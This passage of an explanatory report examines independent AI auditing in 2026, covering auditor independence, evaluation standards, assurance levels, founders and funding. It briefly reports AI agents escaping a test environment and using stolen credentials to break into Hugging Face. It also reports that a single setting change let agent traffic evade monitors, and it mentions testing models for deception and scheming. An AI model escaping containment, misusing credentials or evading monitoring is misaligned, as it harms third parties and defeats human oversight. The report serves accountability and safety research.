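# Independent AI Auditing Firms: How They Start, How They Are Funded, and What Happens When AI Developers Buy Them

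## What counts as an independent AI auditor

An independent AI auditor is an outside organisation that checks an AI developer's safety claims or practices against evidence and reports a judgement that other people can rely on. AI developers are the companies that train advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Customers, insurers, investors and governments have reasons to want such a judgement, and few of them can inspect these companies themselves. The field is young, and Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026 that no standard yet existed for a rigorous audit. In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed using outside evaluators to confirm that companies were really slowing down AI development.

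So far, developers have mostly set the terms of outside testing. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), they largely control what gets tested, who runs the tests, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) makes the narrower point that developers decide who gets access to a model and in what form. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a company's expertise. These are services to the developer, but an audit is also meant for people who do not take the developer's word.

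### What an outside body can check

A finished model is the easiest thing to check. Testers send it tasks through an API, which lets outside software use the model, and record what it does. Some testers get more access than ordinary customers. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, asks for versions without safety filters or safety training, to measure what a model could do if someone got round the safeguards. Test results go out of date quickly because the developer can change a model's behaviour without changing the model itself, by connecting a new tool or relaxing a filter. Kalkar and colleagues want every new version to trigger a fresh review.

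A training run, the long computation that produces a model, is harder to examine. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing checkpoints, which are copies of the model that the developer saves during training. A tendency to deceive might rise during training and then fall sharply, leaving no trace in the final version. Outsiders could also sample the practice tasks on which the model earns rewards and check whether it can earn them by cheating. In compute accounting, the auditor compares the computing power a company has used with the training it has declared, looking for the gap a hidden run would leave. This is technically difficult, and light audits have to trust the company's figures.

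Safety procedures include the rules for approving a release, the protection of model files against theft, and the systems that monitor a company's own AI agents at work. Auditors check these procedures by reading documents, conducting interviews and usually working in the company's offices. In March 2026, one employee of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's agent monitoring. Charnock and colleagues report that changing a single software setting relabelled an agent's traffic, which the monitors then missed entirely. Testing the model through an API would not have exposed that flaw. Outsiders who work this way are called embedded assessors. OpenAI has since promised them employee-like access too.

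*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that an auditor should ultimately judge the whole company to avoid an "abstraction error", which means examining one part correctly and then drawing the wrong conclusion about the rest. For example, a developer's flagship product may be well controlled while a riskier model runs internally with wider permissions. An accurate report on the flagship alone could mislead readers about the company.

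### Four kinds of organisation

An evaluator tests a model's abilities or behaviour, and might report only how many hacking tasks the model completed. An auditor also judges whether the developer's claims are justified. METR did this in May 2026, after Anthropic had argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* drew on non-public material and concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

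Makers of testing tools sell or give away software, and the users choose the tests, run them and draw the conclusions. Firms contracted to improve a model might supply training data, look for faults that the developer wants to remove, or alter the model's inner workings. All four kinds of organisation may employ people who try to make a model misbehave, but they differ in who gets the result and what the client is paying for.

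| Organisation | Closest kind | Main work | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Evaluator, at times auditor | Measures what AI agents can do; reviews developers' risk reports | Nonprofit |
| Apollo Research | Evaluator | Tests models for deception and scheming | Nonprofit at its start in 2023 |
| Transluce | Evaluator and toolmaker | Studies model behaviour; builds public tools for understanding AI systems | Nonprofit |
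| Goodfire | Toolmaker and model improver | Develops ways to read and change a model's inner workings | Public benefit corporation |
| Promptfoo | Toolmaker | Makes software for testing and attacking AI applications | Ordinary company |
| AVERI | Standards body | Develops standards for audits and does not sell them | Nonprofit |

A public benefit corporation has shareholders, like an ordinary company, but its charter also commits it to a public purpose. Its owners can still sell it. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, although a developer can hire its staff.

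None of the six is purely an auditor, though METR comes closest. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) records that AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. AVERI writes so much about audits that it is easy to mistake for an audit firm.

General business firms are also entering the field. In September 2026, Anthropic partnered with the consulting company Accenture on what Kalkar and colleagues call a full-service evaluation practice. Brundage and colleagues would also allow law firms, accounting firms and security testers to audit, but they rule out a developer's internal audit department, however separate it is from the product teams.

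### Independence and its five parts

Independence in fact means the audited company does not influence the auditor's judgement. Independence in appearance means an informed outsider would see no reason to think it does. Nobody can observe an auditor's judgement directly, so rules tend to focus on appearances. Charnock and colleagues note that registered financial audit firms in the United States must describe in writing, before accepting a client and every year afterwards, any relationship that someone might reasonably think bears on their independence.

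An auditor can be independent in fact without appearing so, or the reverse. Someone who holds shares in a developer may still judge it honestly, but outsiders cannot know that. METR's unfavourable finding about Anthropic is decent evidence that METR is independent in fact, though one such finding is not enough to establish it. It helps to assess an AI auditor's ownership, income, staff, access and publication separately.

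A developer may own part of an auditor, and an auditor's employees may own shares in a developer. Many specialists hold such shares, and former employees of a private company cannot easily sell theirs at short notice. Brundage and colleagues would therefore let audit team members keep shares in the company under audit if they disclose them, except for the lead auditor, who could not hold any directly.

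Fee dependence is the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client. Other professions often consider independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of annual fees. Those limits are hard to apply to AI auditing because there are so few leading developers. An auditor that earned all its fees equally from six of them would get almost 17% from each, which exceeds both limits. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold, unless auditors find other kinds of client.

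Auditors may be less independent if they hope to work for the developer next or have just left it. A cooling-off period addresses both problems by temporarily barring auditors from joining a developer they have audited and former employees from auditing the developer they left. It does less to prevent auditors from becoming friends with the developer's staff. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that seating auditors among a developer's employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

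The need for access can compromise even an auditor that takes no money. If the developer decides each time whether to grant access, it may refuse an auditor that wrote a harsh report the year before. An independent auditor needs access rights that the developer can't revoke over a critical report, and enough freedom to investigate unexpected findings.

Independence in publication depends on who controls what outsiders can read. Amodei's proposal would let Anthropic remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks any such right concedes too much. Charnock and colleagues would keep a narrow right to redact, but have the evaluator state whether the missing passages matter to the conclusions. That seems better, because some details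 would help an attacker, and readers would at least know how far to trust the published version.

An auditor is sustainable if it can pay its costs year after year without giving up any of these five. A nonprofit that depends on a two-year grant may be fully independent and still fail this test. A profitable firm also fails if it keeps its largest client by letting that client edit the reports.

### AEF-1

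The closest thing to a shared rulebook is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, first issued in a version dated 4 December 2025. Evaluators wrote it themselves through the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. Transluce's notice for the network's launch event in San Diego, *AI Evaluator Forum*, lists speakers from METR, AVERI and SecureBio, among others.

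SecureBio, which helped develop the standard, has published an account of how it follows it:

- **Access:** SecureBio tests a version as close as possible to the one the developer will release, and tells readers if its access was too limited to judge an important risk.
- **Conflicts of interest:** It refuses any payment that depends on the results, discloses who funded the work, and gives developers no control over its research.
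- **Autonomy:** It chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and wording of its public reports. Developers see a draft so that they can identify confidential business information.
- **Transparency:** It reports which tests it ran, with what settings, on which versions and for how long.
- **Sensitive information:** It withholds hazardous details and protected intellectual property, but developers cannot strike out poor results.

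This covers access and publication well but is weaker on income. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, and its account mentions no limit on how much of its income may come from one developer and no cooling-off period for staff. AEF-1 relies on disclosure here, which lets readers give a finding less weight but does not remove the pressure on whoever wrote it. In 2026 the forum endorsed stricter terms for embedded assessors, under which they should avoid significant commercial ties to the companies they assess.

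### AI Assurance Levels

AEF-1 sets conditions for running an evaluation. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to address the separate question of how much confidence an audit deserves. The last column below gives their estimates at that time. The estimates for the top two levels assumed heavy investment starting soon.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What could still escape it | Ready |
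|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several model versions through an API; some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Already in use |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Main systems in more depth; safety records; staff across several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
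| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; any decision or process | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware and facilities, at short notice | Wholly new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor might say that it had found no sign in three weeks of testing that a model could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, it could say that it had repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that managers followed the release procedure. An AAL-4 audit, which borrows from arms control, should hold up even if the company actively tries to cheat. It is intended for uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

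Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits, though they concede that some other professions would not call work at this level an audit. In that review, METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on good faith. For a later sabotage report, on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February draft and the March revision and pointed readers to the first, so Anthropic could improve the text while METR's original opinion stayed public.

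Higher levels also have stricter rules about independence. AAL-1 requires only standard disclosure of conflicts. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods and requires the auditor's income to be spread across clients. At AAL-3, the money must come from someone other than the audited company. Under a developer-pays arrangement, the developer chooses the auditor and pays its fee, so the auditor cannot reach AAL-3 however good its tests are.

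### A firm that also sells the repair

Suppose a firm tests a developer's model, finds that it deceives users, and sells the developer a tool to correct the fault. The firm's tests may be excellent, and it may understand the model better than any rival firm does. With so few experts available, that is a serious argument for using the firm.

An auditor that also sells a tool for repairing models has an incentive to find problems before the sale, because a frightening result helps sell the tool. After the sale, it has to test the repaired model, and a poor result would count against its own product. Publishing the fee for the test would not help much if most of the firm's money came from the tool.

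An auditor can recommend a repair without selling it, so giving advice doesn't in itself compromise independence. Security testers routinely find a weakness, help the client fix it and then attack again, and Brundage and colleagues treat that cooperation as a model for AI. But they also want audit firms to keep strict boundaries between audits and other services such as consulting.

Under the definitions above, the firm is an evaluator and a toolmaker, but not an independent auditor of that developer. It takes money from the developer, and it would not appear independent even if its staff were scrupulous. It could still run specialist tests for a lead auditor who has nothing else to sell, provided that the lead auditor discloses the connection and someone else judges whether the repair worked. It might also audit a different developer, although it would be less independent if it hoped to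 sell the tool there next. A toolmaker that gives its software away and takes no money from the developer avoids most of these problems, but it should still let others judge its tool.

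## Whether people who leave AI developers start audit firms

Some people who leave AI developers start organisations in the auditing field, but these are mostly nonprofits that test models or write standards, and hardly any are firms that sell audits. Of six well-known organisations in the field, former OpenAI employees run two, METR and AVERI. One founder of Goodfire came from Google, as did one founder of Irregular, a company that tests how well models can hack. The founders of Apollo Research and Transluce came from universities and smaller research groups.

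| Organisation | Started | Legal form | Founders' earlier work | From a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 2022, inside another nonprofit; separate since 2023 | Nonprofit | Beth Barnes: DeepMind, then OpenAI | Yes |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | Nonprofit at its start | Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues: university research and smaller AI safety groups | No |
| Irregular | 2023, as Pattern Labs | Ordinary company | Dan Lahav: IBM; Omer Nevo: Google Research | One of two |
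| Transluce | 2024 | Nonprofit | Jacob Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann: universities | No |
| Goodfire | 2024 | Public benefit corporation | Tom McGrath: Google DeepMind; Eric Ho and Dan Balsam: a recruitment software company | One of three |
| AVERI | 2025; public launch in January 2026 | Nonprofit | Miles Brundage: OpenAI | Yes |

The table lists six prominent organisations, not every one in the field. It is based on the founders' main jobs in the years before they started them and ignores short research visits. The evidence is strongest for METR and AVERI, whose founders have publicly described their careers. The table omits Nightingale because its founders' earlier employers are unconfirmed, and it may miss firms that started later in 2026. It also favours organisations that publish, so it could easily miss a small firm that tests models under confidentiality agreements.

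People who left AI developers therefore started two of the six organizations on a strict count and four on a generous one. Irregular is the doubtful case because Nevo's work at Google included tracking wildfires from satellite images, which is very different from training large models. None of the four is a commercial firm set up mainly to audit developers. Irregular is an evaluator, Goodfire makes tools, METR is funded by donations, and AVERI does not sell audits.

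### Miles Brundage and AVERI

Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, first as a research scientist, then as head of policy research and finally as senior adviser on "AGI readiness". In that last role he told executives and the board how prepared the company and the world were for AI with broadly human abilities. His teams started the programme in which outsiders picked by OpenAI attack its models, and they led the work on its first few system cards, the safety reports that a developer writes to accompany its new models.

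Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that the limits on what he could publish had become too much for him, though he thought it reasonable for a company to review its researchers' writing and had helped draft several versions of OpenAI's rules. He also doubted that he could be impartial about people he worked with every day, and thought outsiders were right to be wary of policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He did not resign in protest, and told readers that OpenAI was a good place for most people to work, though he also wrote that neither it nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI.

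OpenAI offered to support whatever Brundage did next with funding, free use of its models and early access to new ones, and it promised not to review his work before publication. He put off deciding whether to accept because the support might reduce his independence, or at least make others doubt it. He had never started a nonprofit, and he asked readers for help with fundraising, management and finding cofounders.

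AVERI launched publicly 15 months later, with a team of seven. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* does not list OpenAI as a donor, although OpenAI and four other developers had offered free use of their models. No single donor provided most of the funding. Several donors were current or former employees of leading developers, the companies that AVERI wants others to audit, but none were executives. Brundage told Jeremy Kahn of Fortune that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability.

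Brundage expected existing accounting and testing firms, or new startups, to carry out the audits (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). AVERI itself plans a few pilot audits and builds tools for auditors. One tool is BenchRisk, a method by Brundage's colleague Sean McGregor for assessing the tests used to grade models. An auditor could use it to vouch for the quality of a developer's private tests without publishing the questions.

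Brundage's choice makes sense given that he said he learned at OpenAI that nobody forces developers to work with outside experts. An audit firm founded in 2024 would have had only a handful of possible clients, all free to refuse. AVERI is instead trying to persuade insurers, investors, business customers and governments to ask for audits. If it succeeds, former developer staff may find it easier to start firms, but we can infer little from Brundage's choice about whether they want to.

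### How METR started and whom it hired

METR began in 2022 as a team within the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano had founded after leading safety research at OpenAI. The team tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, and became a separate nonprofit later that year. Its founder, Beth Barnes, had also worked at OpenAI. According to her profile on METR's website, she helped the company set safety targets and checked code-writing models for signs of misaligned behaviour before release. Before that, at DeepMind, she worked with the chief scientist on forecasting progress in deep learning.

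So Barnes had done much the same work inside a developer that METR later did from outside. In an online comment, she said METR had published a clarification of its role because some people wrongly thought it officially oversaw all the leading developers and would raise the alarm if something went wrong. She also worried that METR would discourage others from starting evaluation or audit organisations if it seemed to have the field covered.

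METR's work has since moved closer to auditing. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, examine its internal records, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Such work depends on knowing how a developer operates, and METR has hired people with that knowledge. Tom Cunningham, an economist, joined from OpenAI in 2025, and an Anthropic employee moved to METR around September 2026. METR's staff list does not give previous employers, so outsiders cannot easily tell what share of its staff came from developers.

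METR has also become stricter about money from developers' staff. Barnes once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now says it cannot accept donations from employees of leading AI companies or donations made at their direction. AVERI accepts both. AVERI currently leaves the auditing to others, but this difference will be harder to defend once its pilot audits begin.

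### Where other leavers went

Leaving an AI developer does not naturally lead people into auditing, or there would be many more audit organisations. Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left over the preceding few months. Three prominent people who left OpenAI wanted to work on safer AI and chose to do it at other companies that build AI. John Schulman, a cofounder, and Jan Leike, who had publicly criticised OpenAI's safety culture, went to Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, another cofounder, started a new model company.

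In January 2026, *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) reported that Anthropic was still drawing alignment researchers away from OpenAI. It also reported the departure of Andrea Vallone, one of OpenAI's senior safety research leads. OpenAI broke up Brundage's AGI Readiness team when he left and, according to The Next Web, disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. These closures put experienced people on the job market, but rival developers could offer them similar work immediately.

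People who leave a developer can also return to it. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left OpenAI and helped its former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, found the model company Thinking Machines. Both returned to OpenAI in January 2026, along with Sam Schoenholz, a member of Thinking Machines' founding team (Fortune, 2026). An auditor who may want to return to a developer has a reason not to offend it.

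Fewer former employees went into government or public debate. Christiano joined the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI the same year, founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about advanced AI. Forecasting and advocacy need less cooperation from developers than auditing does, because a forecaster can work from public information without asking a former employer for access.

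The resignations of autumn 2026 were more openly about safety. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction. The Hugging Face break-in contributed to his decision, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Someone with Robinson's experience would be an obvious recruit for an audit firm, since auditors have to judge the kind of document he used to produce.

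On 8 October, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded employees to leave the leading developers. If many people followed his advice, auditors would have more candidates to hire, but they could learn less about the systems they audit. Developers would have fewer employees who wanted audits to succeed, and outside auditors depend on such people to explain how systems work and where to look.

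### What holds founders back

A former employee's best asset is inside knowledge, such as which records a safety team keeps, who really approves a release and which tests staff distrust. But this knowledge goes out of date quickly. Brundage accepted that he would lose some information about the most advanced systems by leaving, although he thought enough was public for his purposes. That loss matters less to a policy researcher than to an auditor. Someone who left in 2024 has never seen the agent systems that developers used internally in 2026, so a firm that relies on one founder's knowledge needs either to regain access or to keep recruiting people who left more recently.

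People who combine technical skill with an understanding of governance are rare and expensive to hire. Kahn noted that the companies they might audit often lure them away with lucrative offers. Barnes said METR's main constraint was finding excellent researchers and engineers, and that rising pay at AI companies meant it had to raise more money to compete for them. A founder who leaves a developer has to accept a pay cut and then persuade colleagues to accept one too.

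People who leave an AI developer stop receiving its salary, but they may find it harder to give up their shares. Barnes wrote that she had sold all her OpenAI shares to reduce any real or perceived conflict with METR's work, and that she would have done so earlier but could sell only occasionally. OpenAI did not let her give the shares to charity, put them in a charitable fund or transfer them to another employee. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of their eventual value. The pledge reduced her personal stake, but she still stood to gain from the other 20% if OpenAI succeeded.

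Her case shows that a well-meaning founder may hold a conflicting interest for years without being able to dispose of it quickly. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) addresses such conflicts by keeping anyone with a financial interest in a company under evaluation away from that company. This works well for a large team. In a firm of five, where the founder both owns shares in the developer and is the leading expert on it, the rule could remove the main reason for hiring the firm.

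People can also have legal duties to a developer after they leave. When Barnes left OpenAI, she signed an agreement that included a promise not to disparage the company. In 2024, OpenAI told her by email that it would release her from that promise, but she was unsure whether the email was legally binding because the original agreement required both sides to sign any change. She did not think the clause had kept her from making reasonable, factual criticisms, and she said she had never worried about losing her shares over it. It may have influenced her less directly, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements so that developers would trust her with confidential information.

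Barnes thought confidentiality agreements were a stronger restraint than the promise not to disparage, because they cover anything an employee learned, whether or not it is flattering. A former employee may know that a safety process is weak and still be unable to say so until someone finds the same weakness independently. Barnes also pointed to informal pressure. A developer can become less willing to cooperate on research, or make life harder for a critic's friends who still work there. A founder who plans to audit a former employer needs its goodwill, and so has more to lose by speaking out than a former employee who becomes a campaigner.

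Even a founder with money and staff may not get access to developers' systems. Barnes thought that developers' reluctance to share access and information limited outside evaluation more than METR's own capacity or expertise did. She was responding to the suggestion that Anthropic would gladly do more with outside evaluators if capable ones existed, which she called misleading. Developers have since promised much more access, but a new firm still has to persuade a developer to choose it over METR or another established organization.

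### The OpenAI dismissals

In early October 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak said OpenAI had accused them over their contacts with outside safety organisations. Both had moved to OpenAI from outside evaluation, Balesni from Apollo Research and Korbak from the UK government's AI Security Institute. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up.

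Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI had told him, only in conversation, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and had not said which messages it meant. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni, who had also helped investigate the break-in, said the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking and denied sharing any of OpenAI's intellectual property. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, he had removed sensitive details from material before passing it on.

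Wang said the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing her was that she had opened an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove that access afterwards. All three thought the stated reasons were pretexts for punishing people who raised safety concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

OpenAI denied this. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it called the matter a breach of trust. OpenAI told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. It also said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter and remained committed to outside evaluators.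 METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has not described the violations in enough detail to check, and only the researchers have described what managers told them. Both sides could be partly right, since an employee may break an information rule while sincerely trying to help an investigator. OpenAI said the problem went "beyond" the work with evaluators, so that work may have been part of the case.

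The timing was bad for OpenAI in any event, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised wider access for outside evaluators about three weeks earlier, on 12 September. Whatever OpenAI intended, employees who deal with those evaluators now have a reason to say as little as possible. They are also the employees most likely to join an evaluator or start one. A written list of what a designated contact may share, agreed before the investigation begins, would protect the employee from vague accusations and the company from leaks.

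### Whether former staff make the best auditors

In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Axios, September 2026), Curi reports that developers and safety officials argue that former employees are well suited to judging what models can do, and that AI research has always been a small field where everyone knows everyone. The argument about skills is strongest for work such as testing checkpoints from a training run or looking for ways round a monitoring system, because few people have done this work outside a developer. Someone who has built a monitoring system will also have a good idea of what the builders of another one have missed.

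Other parts of an audit need different experience. A financial auditor may be better at finding that managers signed a safety form after the release it was supposed to authorise. A professional hacker may be better at testing whether an outsider could steal the model. Kahn quotes Brundage's suggestion of "dream teams" that would combine people from audit firms, security testing, safety nonprofits and universities. Apollo Research and Transluce are further evidence that an evaluator's founders don't have to come from a developer, although neither case shows how well their staff would audit a whole company.

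Former employees may also keep the developer's idea of what is worth measuring. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and often leave out how often a model creates software vulnerabilities or how much its answers vary with the wording of a request. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, so it has its own reasons to criticise the existing tests. But his point is plausible, because developers designed some of those tests to advertise their models.

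The main argument against relying on former staff concerns personal ties. Some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies, and Curi reported two examples involving METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. The other example was the Anthropic employee who had moved to METR. Critics also pointed to evaluators' links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long supported AI safety research.

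METR replied that it takes no funding from leading developers, and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. The first point addresses fee dependence, not the complaint about marriage and careers. The second is a better answer, because it means that no investigator was married to a board member during the work. However, the appointment came at most a few weeks after METR's report, and an informed outsider would want to know when OpenAI first discussed the seat with Christiano. The problem is with independence in appearance, since nothing in the reporting suggests that the marriage influenced the findings. It will be greater the next time METR examines OpenAI.

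METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports on companies. The obvious way to handle the marriage is to give the investigator no part in judging OpenAI while Christiano sits on the board. The new recruit is a harder case, because moving someone to a rival's audit only works if they have no stake in how the rival fares. METR could keep a former Anthropic employee off Anthropic reviews, but that person might still own Anthropic shares, which could gain value from a damaging report on OpenAI.

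No published comparison shows that audit teams with former developer staff find more faults than teams without them, so the claim that former staff make the best auditors remains untested. They are probably the best people to work out how a model or a monitoring system could fail, but they are a poor choice to sign the final judgement on a company they recently left. In a small firm founded by two former colleagues from the same developer, the same people would have to do both jobs, which is a good reason to recruit a lead auditor from elsewhere.

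## What audits cost and who pays for them

An audit firm's main expense is staff whom AI developers would also like to hire. The clearest public figure for what such staff cost comes from AVERI, although it does not sell audits. Kahn reported that by January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff and two years of operations. That is about $464,000 per person per year, including rent, computing and all other expenses. A firm that tests models every day would probably spend more.

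### Where the money goes

Staff pay is the largest cost. A developer's offer of $1 million a year in salary and shares would be more than twice the total AVERI budgets for one post. Nonprofit evaluators have no shares to offer, which gives them a practical reason to become companies.

Embedded work raises the cost of an audit because staff have to be near the developer. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026*, the organisation had three people in a new San Francisco office, wanted at least ten there by the end of 2026, and was about to open an office in Washington.

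Testing uses a lot of computing power because testers measure what an AI agent can do by running it on long tasks many times. Developers often cover this cost by letting testers use their models free of charge. Grants can also pay for it. In July 2026 the grant-maker Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI progress, $600,000 for computing alone, which is more than AVERI budgets for a person for a year.

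Security is expensive because an evaluator may have access to an unreleased model or know how a developer's defences work. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality, and only a closed group inside METR may see information at the strictest level. Staff who cannot discuss a job with colleagues work more slowly, so security also raises salary costs. In August 2026 METR disclosed two incidents from earlier that year. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and attackers later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes nobody reached sensitive information. A firm of five needs much the same defences as a firm of 50 but has fewer jobs to spread the cost over.

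An auditor also needs more insurance than an evaluator that reports test scores, because the auditor invites investors and customers to rely on its judgement. Some of them may sue if a model it approved later causes a large loss. Insurers have few past claims from AI audits to base a price on, so they may charge a lot or exclude the events that matter most.

Idle time between audits is another cost. Transluce's first embedded assessment at OpenAI runs for six weeks from early December 2026. The two organisations plan a larger one in early 2027 but have not settled the details. A nonprofit can fill such a gap with its own research, but a commercial firm has to either keep paying its team without knowing when the next job starts, or let people go and risk losing them to a developer.

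Rules that protect independence can lengthen these gaps. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, lists cooling-off periods among the protocols for its four assessors, Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. During such a period, a firm may be paying a specialist who cannot work for one of its few clients. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team, so Transluce could lose time replacing anyone OpenAI rejects.

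### An illustrative budget

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a job for which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, or two person-years in total. At AVERI's planned cost per person, this work would cost about $0.93 million. That figure is illustrative and does not describe what any firm charges.

A firm must charge more than $0.93 million per job to cover its costs, because its staff also spend unpaid time training, preparing tests, finding clients and waiting. Suppose the firm has 14 people, costs $6.5 million a year to run and spends 70% of its staff time on paid work. It has 9.8 person-years to sell, enough for about five jobs, so it must charge about $1.3 million for each to cover its costs. The table shows how the result changes with the share of paid time, assuming every job is for a different client and the firm makes no profit.

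| Staff time on paid work | Jobs a year | Price per job | Income from one client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.3 | $1.03 million | 16% |
| 70% | 4.9 | $1.33 million | 20% |
| 50% | 3.5 | $1.86 million | 29% |

A firm with more idle time has to charge more, and it also depends more on each client. If the middle firm lost one of its five clients, its income would fall from $6.5 million to $5.2 million, but its costs would stay the same. It would have to dismiss about three people, charge the other four clients about $1.6 million each, or draw on savings. At a profit margin of 10%, it would need two good years to save enough to replace one client's fees for a year.

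A small commercial auditor would be in that financial position when deciding how to word a damaging report. A large accounting firm could easily absorb the loss of a $1.3 million client, which is an argument for letting such firms into the field even if they have to hire most of the technical experts they need.

### Donations and free computing

METR has avoided this position by relying on donations. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. In November 2025, METR (2025) said that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026, or about $15 million in total. By August 2026, METR had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, nearly five times that total, though donors may pay them over several years.

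METR takes no payment for its evaluations or its reviews of developers' risk reports, and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It does accept access to models and what it calls "significant free tokens". Developers bill for the use of a model by the token, a small unit of text.

Access matters a great deal to this work. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, and it produced 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that people can download and run themselves.

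METR uses free tokens from AI developers both to test those developers' models and to do its general research and engineering. Tokens for testing are part of the cost of the test, and it seems reasonable for the developer to bear that cost. But a developer that supplies tokens for general work is subsidising METR, which would have to find the money elsewhere if the supply stopped. METR could address much of this concern by publishing the list-price value of the tokens each developer provides. It could also buy the tokens for its general work, as any other customer does.

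Transluce has made a similar arrangement. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, dated 13 November 2026, neither the organisation nor its staff will accept payment from OpenAI for the pilot. OpenAI will cover the computing, provide devices and lend the team a workspace. These all serve the assessment, so they look less like a subsidy than METR's general-purpose tokens do. But Transluce's promise covers only this pilot, while METR's policy covers all its evaluation work. Transluce also makes tools, and it said in an appeal for donations that developers had used its systems in aligning models such as Claude 4.

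METR's refusal to accept payment removes the most obvious reason to doubt its reports, but it leaves charities paying for work that benefits some of the richest companies in the world. Free testing also makes it harder for anyone else to charge. A new firm that needed $1.3 million for a job would be competing with respected nonprofits that ask for nothing, and a developer could reasonably wonder what it would get for the extra money. This may be one reason why so few firms sell audits.

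### Fees from developers

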